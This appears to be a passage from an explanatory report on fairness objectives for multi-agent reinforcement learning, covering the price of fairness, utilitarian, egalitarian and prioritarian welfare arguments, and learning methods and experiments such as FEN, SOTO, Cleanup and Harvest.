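With n parties, the price of fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) later gave the exact worst case for proportional fairness, which is slightly lower than this bound unless n is a square number.

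| Number of parties | Proportional fairness, original bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |

A two-party example reaches the max-min bound. Let each party's maximum payoff be 1, and let the best payoff pairs lie on a straight line from (1, 0.5) to (0, 1). The largest total is 1.5, at (1, 0.5). Max-min fairness selects (2/3, 2/3), with a total of 4/3, which is one ninth (11.1 percent) below the largest total. Proportional fairness loses none of the total here because (1, 0.5) also has the largest product.

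Equality reduces total welfare more as the number of parties grows, because serving one party can take resources from several others. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with a communication network. In a small version, three links of capacity 1 form a line, three short connections use one link each, and two long connections use all three. Giving all the capacity to the short connections yields a total rate of 3. Max-min fairness gives each of the five connections a rate of 1/3, for a total of 5/3, because each unit given to a long connection takes a unit from all three short ones.

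The bounds are looser when the parties' maxima differ, as they do in the running example. For maxima of 4 and 2, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a worst-case loss of 25 percent under either rule. This happens when the frontier is a straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 2), where both rules select (2, 1) and the total falls from 4 to 3. The loss in the running example is smaller, at 10 percent, because player 2 still gets 1 at the outcome with the largest total.

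Cao and colleagues also show that proportional fairness between two parties never loses more than 50 percent of the maximum total, however unequal the parties' maximum payoffs are. Requiring equal payoffs can lose much more. If the frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 1), proportional fairness selects (50, 0.5) and loses about half of the total, while equality gives each party about 0.99 and loses 98 percent.

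The price of fairness can also be high when the set of achievable payoffs is not convex. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a decision maker who can give everything to one of two parties, for a payoff of 1, or split the resources, for a tiny payoff of ε each. Max-min fairness selects the split, and its price is 1 − 2ε, which is close to 100 percent. Tossing a coin to decide who gets everything would remove the loss and give each party 0.5 on average, which is a fair solution if an equal chance is as fair as an equal share.

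### Harsanyi's case for the total

Utilitarians hold that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it, so for them any loss of total welfare makes an outcome worse. For a long time they said little about why welfare should be added up. Greaves finds no attempt in Jeremy Bentham's work to justify summing in particular (*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). The economist John Harsanyi offered a proof that welfare should be summed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

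The proof concerns prospects, which are lotteries over outcomes. In expected utility theory, the value of a prospect is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Lotteries also determine the utility scale. If a person's worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1, an outcome with utility 0.7 is as good for them as a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst.

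Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking, which orders prospects by how good they are overall, follows it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call this condition ex ante Pareto.

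In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the derivation with two people, Ann and Bob. Let V(a, s) be the moral value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is s, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

1. Compare two coin tosses. One gives Ann a and Bob s on heads, and gives both of them 0 on tails. The other gives Ann a and Bob 0 on heads, and gives Ann 0 and Bob s on tails.
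2. Under either toss, Ann has an even chance of a and Bob has an even chance of s. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.
3. Since the moral ranking follows expected utility theory, the two averages must be equal: ½V(a, s) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, s). As V(0, 0) is 0, this gives V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s).
4. For Ann, a utility of a is as good as a chance a of her best outcome, and Bob gets 0 either way. Ex ante Pareto then gives V(a, 0) = a · V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, s) = s · V(0, 1).
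5. Writing w for V(1, 0) and v for V(0, 1), the moral value is V(a, s) = wa + vs, a weighted sum of the two utilities.

The proof does not show that the weights are equal. Since the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, one can always choose units that make the weights disappear, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out. But this doesn't establish that a unit for Ann matters as much as a unit for Bob. Harsanyi argues for equal weights by considering what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. He concludes, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, that such a person would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. In the running example, someone with an even chance of being either player expects 2.5 from B and 2 from S.

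A penalty on the gap conflicts with step 2. Suppose b = 1/2 and a coin toss gives both players 2 on heads and 0 on tails. The two outcomes score 4 and 0, for an average of 2. If the coin instead decides which player gets 2.2 and which gets nothing, each player's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.1, so both prefer the second toss. But each of its outcomes scores 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, so the function ranks it lower.

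An egalitarian has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Penalising only the gap between expected payoffs satisfies ex ante Pareto as long as b is below 1, but the moral ranking then violates expected utility theory. Penalising the gap between actual payoffs violates ex ante Pareto instead. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi's theorem is valid, but its premises exclude the view that the pattern of outcomes across people matters.

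The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also object that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people rank lotteries and may not measure wellbeing. Suppose that a guaranteed wellbeing of 4 is as good for each person as an even chance of 16 or 0. Each person's utility could then be the square root of their wellbeing. Wellbeing levels of (9, 0) give a total wellbeing of 9 and a total utility of 3. Levels of (4, 4) give a total wellbeing of 8 and a total utility of 4. Harsanyi's sum therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, although it contains less wellbeing.

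Greaves replies that the example presupposes a numerical scale of wellbeing independent of lotteries. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "wellbeing" and "happiness" were ambiguous between several scales, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. On her account, the dispute is largely about what "wellbeing" means. This defends Harsanyi's claim to have supported utilitarianism but weakens its practical force, because maximising the sum on one scale can mean favouring equality on another.

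### Rawls and Sen on adding across people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism overlooks the separateness of persons. One person may sensibly accept a bad Monday for a much better Tuesday, since the loss and the benefit both fall on them. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. If one person received both payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky, 4 and 1 would be better than 2 and 2. But when the payoffs go to two people, player 1's extra 2 does not compensate player 2 for getting 1 less.

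Like Harsanyi, Rawls asked what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, but he thought they would guard against the worst position. They would therefore choose S, which guarantees at least 2, over B, which guarantees only 1. Greaves points out that this rule is highly non-standard, whereas Harsanyi relies on standard decision theory. Taken literally, the rule would mean choosing a certain 2 over an even chance of 1,000 or 1.99. Rawls defended it only for an exceptional choice, in which people cannot estimate probabilities and some outcomes would be intolerable.

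The objection from separateness does not show that a designer should penalise gaps. Inequity-averse welfare also sets one person's loss against another's gain, and with b = 1/2 it favours taking 2 from player 1 to give 1 to player 2. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Applied to payoffs, it ranks (2, 2) above (10, 1.9) because the worst-off party gets 0.1 less in the second outcome. Inequity-averse welfare with b = 1/2 gives these outcomes 4 and 7.85, so it ranks the second higher because the large gain for one party outweighs the small loss for the weaker one.

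Rawls's principle also applies only to a limited extent to a bargain between two agents. Rawls proposed it for a society's basic institutions and wrote in 1974 that it was not meant for small-scale situations. It compares people's shares of primary goods, such as opportunities, income and wealth, rather than their welfare. A designer who cites Rawls to justify maximising the smaller reward is therefore using his formula without most of his argument for it.

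Sen's more direct objection in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) is that the sum does not reflect how welfare is distributed. It gives (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) the same score. Bertsimas and colleagues make the same point when they call the sum neutral towards inequality.

When money is being divided, utilitarians usually reply that an extra dollar tends to do more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximizing total welfare tends to require a fairly equal division. Sen counters with the case of someone who, because of a disability, gets half as much utility from any income as another person does. Suppose the two have 10 units of income to share and utility rises with the square root of income. Total utility is then highest when the disabled person gets 2 units and the other person gets 8, for utilities of about 1.4 and 5.7. The person who was already worse off at any given income also receives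 less income. Dividing the income equally would give them utilities of about 2.2 and 4.5 and lower the total by about 5 percent.

Player 2 in the running example is in a similar position to the disabled person in Sen's example, since meeting at B produces more for player 1 than meeting at S produces for anyone. Maximising the total favours whoever turns opportunities into reward more efficiently. A utilitarian can accept this and say that the disabled person's welfare counted as much as the other person's. Sen's example gives a reason to doubt that counting everyone's welfare equally is enough for fairness.

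### The levelling-down objection

The main philosophical objection to valuing equality for its own sake comes from Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when the only change is that the better-off lose something. On this view, if some people were blind and others could see, blinding everyone would be in one way better. Parfit reports that many people find this absurd, because a change that benefits nobody does not seem better in any way.

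For inequity-averse welfare, how strong the objection is depends on b. Suppose player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3 while player 2's stays at 1. The total payoff and the gap between the players both fall by 1.

| Inequity weight b | Score of (4, 1) | Score of (3, 1) | Change in the total | Change in the penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **3.5** | 3 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | **1** | −1 | +1.5 |

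When b is 0.5, the narrower gap raises the function's value, but the loss of total welfare lowers it by more. When b is 1.5, the narrower gap outweighs the loss, so the function scores the change as an improvement. The objection that levelling down is not an improvement in any respect applies to every positive b, but the objection to actually levelling down applies only when b is above 1.

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends equality against Parfit's objection in *Inequality* (1993). Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world in which only some are. But equality is one value among several, so someone who cares about it need not conclude that blinding people would be better overall. This reply fits a function with b below 1, where inequality lowers the score but never by enough to justify a pure loss. It doesn't help a function with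 b above 1, which already combines the two values and ranks the loss as better overall.

Temkin also challenges the idea that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Many people would think an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints is worse in one respect than one in which each group gets what it deserves, even if nobody in it were worse off. If desert can matter even when nobody is worse off, so might equality. Critics can respond that desert and equality differ, and that the example does not show that equality matters in the same way. Still, the example shows that Parfit's objection depends on a general principle that many people have reason to reject.

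The two sides disagree less about what a designer should do than about the philosophy. Both think that destroying some of the advantaged party's reward for no one's benefit would make things worse overall, so both would keep b below 1.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain would find it harder to breathe even if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a badly off person's claim to help does not depend on how anyone else is doing.

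Greaves describes prioritarianism mathematically as adding up a concave transform of each person's wellbeing, a curve that rises more slowly as wellbeing increases. The Atkinson index is based on such curves. Using the curve with ε = 2 means ranking outcomes by the sum of −1/x. The next table compares this ranking with a gap penalty, first in the running example and then after adding 10 to every payoff.

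| Outcome | Inequity-averse welfare, b = 0.5 | Priority view, sum of −1/x |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3.5 | −1.25 |
| (2, 2) | **4** | **−1** |
| (14, 11) | 23.5 | **−0.162** |
| (12, 12) | **24** | −0.167 |

The gap penalty and the priority view both rank (2, 2) above (4, 1). If everyone gains 10, the gap penalty still ranks (12, 12) above (14, 11), because the gaps have not changed. With this curve, the priority view now ranks (14, 11) higher, because its total is larger and neither party is badly off any more.

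The two views also differ on how much a single benefit adds to the score. Suppose one party's payoff rises from 2 to 3. On the priority curve, this adds 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, whatever the other party has. Under the gap penalty with b = 0.5, it adds 1.5 if the other party has 4, because the gap narrows, but only 0.5 if the other party has 1, because the gap widens. With b = 1.5, the same benefit would lower the score by 0.5 if the other party has 1. Under the priority view, a benefit never lowers the score, so the levelling-down objection does not apply.

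Prioritarianism does not escape Harsanyi's argument. Suppose one person can have either a certain wellbeing of 2 or an even chance of 1 or 4, which averages 2.5, and the gamble is better for that person. On the curve above, the certain outcome scores −0.5 and the gamble averages −0.625, so the function ranks the gamble lower even though it is better for the only person affected. A prioritarian can reply that someone who ends up with 1 has a stronger claim than someone who ends up with 4, but this is harder to accept when both are possible futures of the same person.

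Of the two views, prioritarianism gives the stronger reason to favour the weaker party, because it explains why player 2's extra unit matters more without treating player 1's good fortune as a defect. Someone who thinks unfairness lies in how the parties compare will find that explanation incomplete. If two negotiating agents did equal work and one took four fifths of the gains, the complaint would be about the division, even if both principals were very well off.

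### What the rewards would have to measure

All these arguments concern what is good for people, while a welfare function for learning agents uses their rewards. Maximising the total makes sense if a unit of reward represents the same amount of wellbeing for every party. The rewards do not need a common zero point. If player 2's designer adds 3 to that player's payoff from every outcome, the payoffs at the two concerts become (4, 4) and (2, 5). The totals are now 8 and 7, so B's total is still higher by 1.

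A gap penalty requires comparable levels as well as comparable units. After the same change, the gap is 0 at B and 3 at S, so a preference for equality switches from S to B. The priority view also requires both, along with a meaningful curve, because it depends on how badly off each party is. Harsanyi's premises require rewards that reflect each principal's attitude to risk, since agents that maximise expected reward treat a guaranteed 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0 as equally good.

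Cao and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the price of fairness. One may rescale the numbers so that everyone has the same maximum if they only represent each party's preferences, but not if they measure quantities such as money, hours of delay or years of healthy life. Their example is the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States, where 43,617 patients joined the waiting list in 2021 and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Rescaling would treat the best result for a patient who could gain two years as equal to the best result for one who could gain twenty.

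Even when rewards have comparable units, they may represent only a small part of a person's life. Suppose that, outside the game, player 1 has a wellbeing of 1 and player 2 has a wellbeing of 20. Their overall levels are then (5, 21) if they meet at B and (3, 22) at S. Meeting at B gives a larger total, a smaller gap and more to the worse-off person, so a utilitarian, an egalitarian and a prioritarian would all choose it. But under a penalty with b = 0.5 that compares only the rewards inside the game, S would score higher, even though it favours the person who is already better off.

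The link between reward and wellbeing is even weaker when the principals are companies. A reward that measures money saved doesn't show whether the savings reach shareholders, employees or customers, or how well off those people are. Rawls's concern for separate persons and Parfit's concern for the badly off apply to these people, not to the companies. A designer may still want the companies to share the gains evenly, because an even division is easier to agree on or because both companies contributed to the gains, but those reasons don't depend on equality of wellbeing.

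## Why is a fair objective harder to learn than a total?

Standard reinforcement learning can maximise total welfare with almost no changes. The Nash product and the smaller of two payoffs are harder to maximise, because how fair the next reward is depends on who received the earlier ones.

### The Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each state, meaning each situation an agent can be in. They rely on the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

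V(s) = r + γV(s′)

If chance affects what follows, V(s′) is an average over the possibilities. In a game with a reward of 4 in every round and γ = 0.96, the value is 100, which satisfies the equation because 4 + 0.96 × 100 = 100. A learner can start with wrong estimates and repeatedly move each one towards the right-hand side of the equation. It does not need to remember how it reached a state, because its later actions cannot change the rewards it has already received.

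The sum of two parties' values has the same structure:

V₁(s) + V₂(s) = (r₁ + r₂) + γ[V₁(s′) + V₂(s′)]

A designer can therefore treat r₁ + r₂ as the reward of a single agent. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) train cooperative policies this way with an ordinary deep-learning algorithm. They note that Nash welfare has no Bellman equation, so maximising it may require new methods.

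### When the best action depends on the past

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives a two-step example of the difficulty. Party 1 has already received 10 and party 2 nothing. In the last step, the agent can give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The table also includes the mirror case, in which party 2 received the first 10.

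| First step | Second step | Payoffs over both steps | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 10 | **25** | **5** |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 20 | **100** | **10** |
| (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (15, 5) | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 20) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 15) | 20 | **75** | **5** |

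The two actions, (0, 10) and (5, 5), always give the same sum. Under the product and the minimum, (0, 10) is better if party 1 received the first 10, and (5, 5) is better if party 2 did. An agent that sees only the current state cannot choose correctly in both cases. Scoring each step separately does not help either. On the path to (10, 10), the smaller reward is 0 at both steps, so the minimums add up to 0, although the smaller final payoff is 10.

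The same problem can make an agent abandon its own plan. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) gives an example in which the fairest plan from the first state includes an action that no longer looks best once the agent reaches the second state and counts only the rewards still to come. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. It rules out the usual shortcut of working backwards from the last step.

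### Keeping a record of past rewards

One remedy is to include the rewards so far in the state. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) does this when the agent chooses an action. The agent keeps a running total of each party's rewards and a separate estimate of each party's future rewards. It adds the two and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. In the example above, it would add (10, 0) to both options before comparing them.

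In one test, an agent used this method to drive a simulated taxi that serves several routes, aiming for high Nash welfare across them. The method achieved the highest Nash welfare of those tested and the second-highest total. Maximising a weighted sum of the routes' rewards gave the highest total, but it favoured the shortest trips and neglected other routes. When the agent used the same estimates but ignored its running totals, it did worse on both measures.

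Keeping a record of past rewards makes the learning problem much larger. Repeated Bach or Stravinsky has only one state if the past does not matter, but after 100 rounds the players can have 5,151 different pairs of total rewards, even without discounting. Fan and colleagues also found that learning slowed as the number of parties grew.

Even with a perfect record, finding the best policy can be hard. Suppose an agent hands out indivisible items one at a time to people who value them differently. Maximising the Nash welfare of the final division is known to be hard. Fan and colleagues use this result to show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Their own method converges to stable estimates but is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

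Inequity-averse welfare based on smoothed rewards needs a much shorter record. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two smoothed rewards, d = e₁ − e₂, which the agent can update at each step:

d′ = δd + r₁ − r₂

With d included in the state, the function has an ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s, d) = r₁ + r₂ − β|d′| + γV(s′, d′)

Suppose δ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, and both players choose B, for rewards of 4 and 1. If the smoothed rewards were equal before this round, the new gap is 3 and the joint reward is 5 − 0.15 = 4.85. If player 1 was already ahead by 10, the new gap is 12 and the joint reward is 4.4. An agent that did not track the gap d would receive different joint rewards for the same action and could not explain the difference.

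Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise inequity aversion because it makes rewards depend on history, which breaks the assumption that the current state determines them. Adding d to the state answers this criticism if the agents can observe each other's rewards, but companies negotiating with each other may have reasons to hide or misreport theirs. Total welfare has the same problem, and Clifton and Riché say the assumption that reward functions are known is perhaps their most restrictive.

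Stastny and colleagues chose this function largely because it has a Bellman equation, so their use of it in experiments is weak evidence that it measures fairness better than the Nash product does.

### Fair on average or fair in every run

When outcomes are uncertain, a designer also has to decide whether to measure inequality between the players' expected payoffs or their actual payoffs. Suppose the players in the symmetric game with outcomes (3, 2) and (2, 3) toss a coin once to choose the outcome for the whole game. Their expected payoffs are equal, but their actual payoffs always differ by 1. With an inequity weight b of 1/2, the score is 5 if the penalty applies to the expected difference and 4.5 if it applies to the actual difference. If the players take turns instead, each averages 2.5 in every run, apart from a small effect of discounting, and both scores are 5.

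Researchers disagree about which measure to use. Fan and colleagues average the welfare of individual runs, because they do not want to call a policy fair if every run is unfair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes this, arguing that fair treatment requires maximising the welfare of the expected payoffs.

The two standards can favour different policies. Suppose one policy always gives (3, 2), while another picks (5, 0) or (0, 5) by coin toss. The smaller expected payoff is 2 under the first policy and 2.5 under the second, so the coin toss looks fairer. But the smaller actual payoff is always 2 under the first and 0 under the second. A company that deploys thousands of negotiating agents may care mainly about the average, whereas someone who negotiates once gets the result of only one run.

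The choice also affects how much an agent needs to remember. In a two-person version of an example by Fan and colleagues, one person, chosen at random, receives one unit, and the agent then gives one more unit to either person. An agent that remembers the first step can always produce (1, 1). Without that memory, it can do no better than toss a coin, which produces (1, 1) half the time and (2, 0) or (0, 2) otherwise. Both policies give each person an expected payoff of 1, so only a measure of fairness in each run distinguishes them.

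Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove more generally that a single agent serving several parties never needs to remember the past if it maximises a generalised Gini function (explained below) of the parties' expected payoffs, though it may need to act randomly. Two separate agents that can't flip a shared coin may still need to remember past rounds so that they can take turns.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

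In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this distinction to criticise Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Suppose a benefit is worth 1 to either Ann or Bob, and only one of them can have it. Under Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, giving it to Ann scores the same as tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted expected utility theory for an individual's choices but not for society's, so he rejected one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem.

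The next table adds a third option, in which Ann and Bob share the benefit but waste a tenth of it. Both penalties use b = 1/2.

| Option | Expected total | Score with a penalty on the gap between expected payoffs | Score with a penalty on the actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always gets the benefit | **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A coin toss decides | **1** | **1** | 0.5 |
| Each gets 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

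The penalty on the gap between expected payoffs measures inequality of chances, which is the unfairness Diamond was concerned with. The penalty on the actual gap measures inequality of results, so under it a coin toss scores no better than always favouring Ann. The smoothed penalty used by Stastny and colleagues is of this second kind, so Diamond's objection applies to their inequity-averse function as well as to Harsanyi's sum.

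A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if being denied a chance is bad for Bob, his utility should already reflect it. The sum would then favour the coin toss. This reply saves the theorem, but it requires a designer to build rewards that measure how a decision was made as well as what each party received.

Equal chances can also lead to dynamic inconsistency. Once the coin has come up for Ann, giving her the benefit looks the same as having chosen her from the start. An agent that looks only at the future would prefer to toss again after every toss. It can avoid this by committing to the result in advance, or by remembering that Bob has already had his chance.

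### The first learning methods

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced FEN, the Fair-Efficient Network, in which each agent learns from a modified reward:

(ū / c) / (ε + |u/ū − 1|)

Here u is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average across all agents, c is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is a small constant. The numerator rewards the group's efficiency, and the denominator penalises an agent for being above or below the average. With their ε of 0.1, an agent whose reward is 50 percent above or below the average receives a sixth of what it would at the average. FEN compares rewards already received, so its goal is fairness within each run.

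Each agent has several policies and a controller that switches between them. One policy pursues the agent's own reward, while the others learn varied behaviour that can leave resources for other agents. The controller tends to choose the selfish policy when the agent is below average and one of the others when it is above average.

In one test, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. The table shows inequality as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their average. This coefficient is 0 when all the rewards are equal.

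| What the agents learned from | Time the resource was in use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest agent's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0% |
| Average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 5% |
| Lowest agent's reward | 47% | 0.30 | 7% |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 4% |
| FEN's reward, with a single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 10% |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 18% |

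FEN agents used the resource 6 percentage points less of the time than selfish agents did, but divided it far more evenly. Agents trained on the average reward also used the resource less than selfish agents did, although the average is the total divided by four. Jiang and Lu attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a score that depends on everyone's actions. Some of the difficulty of learning a fair objective therefore comes from sharing an objective, whether or not it is fair.

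The comparison with inequity aversion is weaker evidence. Jiang and Lu took their penalty weights from Hughes and colleagues and acknowledged that other weights might change the results greatly. The formula they print also compares current rewards instead of smoothed ones, so it penalizes the agents for inequality even if they take turns perfectly.

In another test, ten agents grew larger and faster whenever they collected a resource, so early winners tended to keep winning. Selfish agents collected 791 resources in total, with individual agents getting between 1 and 202. FEN agents divided resources more evenly without reducing the total. They collected 830, and each agent averaged between 79 and 94 across training runs.

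Siddique, Weng and Zimmer instead trained a single agent to maximise a generalised Gini welfare function. This function sorts the parties' payoffs from lowest to highest and gives more weight to the lower ones. With two parties and weights that add up to 1, it is

w₁ × smaller payoff + w₂ × larger payoff

This equals half the inequity-averse welfare when b = w₁ − w₂. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give b = 0.6. Positive weights keep b below 1, so levelling down never increases welfare.

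Their policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in small steps, don't need a Bellman equation for welfare. Each party's value still has its own Bellman equation, so the algorithm estimates the values separately, then calculates how a small change in the policy would affect each one. It weights the effect on the lower payoff by w₁ and the effect on the higher payoff by w₂.

The same method works for the Nash product if each party's weight is 1 divided by its payoff. The algorithm then compares percentage changes in the payoffs, so in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky it moves the policy from payoffs of (4, 1) towards (3, 1.5) and stops there.

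Siddique, Weng and Zimmer tested the Gini objective on controlling traffic lights, sharing bandwidth in a data centre, and conserving two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. In the conservation task, the Gini weights were in the ratio 2 to 1, equivalent to b = 1/3. The two populations became much more equal, but their combined density was lower than under standard training. At the traffic lights, average waiting times were longer with the Gini objective, though the researchers describe the loss as limited.

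In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to several agents. They objected that FEN assumes equal access to resources, and that a low coefficient of variation does not guarantee efficiency, since the coefficient is also low when everyone gets equally little.

The SOTO method gives each agent one policy for its own reward and another for the group's welfare. Agents mostly use the selfish policy at first and stop using it halfway through training. The group policy receives the selfish policy's suggested action as an input, so an agent that has fallen behind can copy that action. In the test with growing agents, SOTO with a Gini objective achieved a higher total and greater equality than FEN. It also achieved the lowest waiting times in a simulation of nine intersections, where FEN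 failed to learn a stable policy.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods allow a wider choice of welfare function and offer stronger guarantees about training. *FairDICE* (2025) learns from recorded data without trying new actions. Its experiments use α-fairness, a family of functions that ranks positive payoffs in the same order as the Atkinson averages, with α in place of ε.

Siddique, Li and Cao train one network for a whole range of Gini weights, so users can choose among them after training. Their methods had the highest Gini scores in all three test environments. In the conservation task, adding past rewards to the state improved the score further. A version that also acts randomly did best in the task of gathering three kinds of resource, where it collected more in total but less evenly than their other versions.

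Many of the new methods measure fairness by comparing agents' expected payoffs. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its fairness measures this way. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) also use expected payoffs in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. Each of their agents maximises the logarithm of its own value plus a weighted sum of the logarithms of the others' values. Xu and colleagues object that earlier modified rewards encourage fairness at each moment but neglect fairness over the whole game. Their objective avoids that problem, but because it uses expected payoffs, it would count it as fair to toss a coin and favour the winner for an entire run.

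Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues use the same family of functions as *FairDICE* for agents that learn together. The agents update their policies one after another, and each party's gains count for less the higher its expected payoff is. In the idealised version of the algorithm, no round of updates can lower the welfare function. The practical versions approximate the idealised one. In two simulated social dilemmas, they achieved both fairer results and higher totals than the corresponding algorithms trained on total reward. The totals could be higher only because the algorithms trained on total reward had not found the policies that maximise it.

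These functions require positive payoffs, so Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues add a constant ν to each payoff. A large constant weakens the preference for equality. With payoffs of (4, 1) and α = 1, a gain to the weaker party counts four times as much as the same gain to the advantaged party if ν is close to 0, but only about 1.3 times as much if ν is 10. A designer whose agents can suffer large losses would need a large constant, and might have to raise α to compensate.

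The convergence result assumes that all agents maximise the same welfare function. At the resulting equilibrium, no agent can raise the group's score by changing its policy alone. An agent trained for its own principal's reward might still gain by defecting, so the result does not remove the need for retaliation when agents have different makers.

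## When does a dislike of inequality raise the total?

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the more equal outcome has the smaller total, but a social dilemma doesn't have to involve this trade-off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation has the largest total and gives both players the same payoff, so inequity-averse welfare ranks it first whatever the inequity weight b.

A dislike of inequality can also remove the temptation to defect. Suppose each player maximises its own payoff minus a Fehr–Schmidt penalty, with a weight of β on being ahead and α on being behind. A player who defects against a cooperator ends up 3 ahead and gets 0 − 3β, compared with −1 for cooperating. If β is above 1/3, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, with a total of −2 instead of −4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because a player who cooperates alone gets −3 − 3α instead of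 −2, so the preference doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach mutual cooperation.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a dislike of inequality raises the total reward in two five-agent video games that have since become standard tests of cooperation. Each agent sees a small area around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river. Waste appears in the river with probability 1/2 at each step until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each game starts just beyond that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent has to leave the field to do it.

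In Harvest, the agents only have to hold back. An eaten apple regrows faster if there are other apples within two squares:

| Other apples nearby | Chance of regrowing at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |

An agent that eats the last apple in an area immediately gets a reward of 1, but the whole group loses every apple that would have grown there during the rest of the 1,000-step game.

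In both games an agent can also fire a beam that lowers another agent's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1. The papers call this punishment. Each hit lowers the total by 51, as much as 51 apples would raise it.

### Which dislike helps in which game

Selfish agents did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then made some or all of the agents dislike being ahead, which they compare to guilt, or dislike being behind, which they compare to envy.

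| Game | Dislike of being ahead | Dislike of being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Much larger total, if most of the group has the dislike | No improvement |
| Harvest | Slightly larger total | Much larger total, even if only one agent has the dislike |

In Cleanup, when groups of five agents disliked being ahead, two of the five came to clean large amounts of waste regularly. Cleaning is the quickest way for such an agent to reduce its penalty for being ahead, because it produces apples for others to eat. An agent that dislikes being behind can fine the free riders, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

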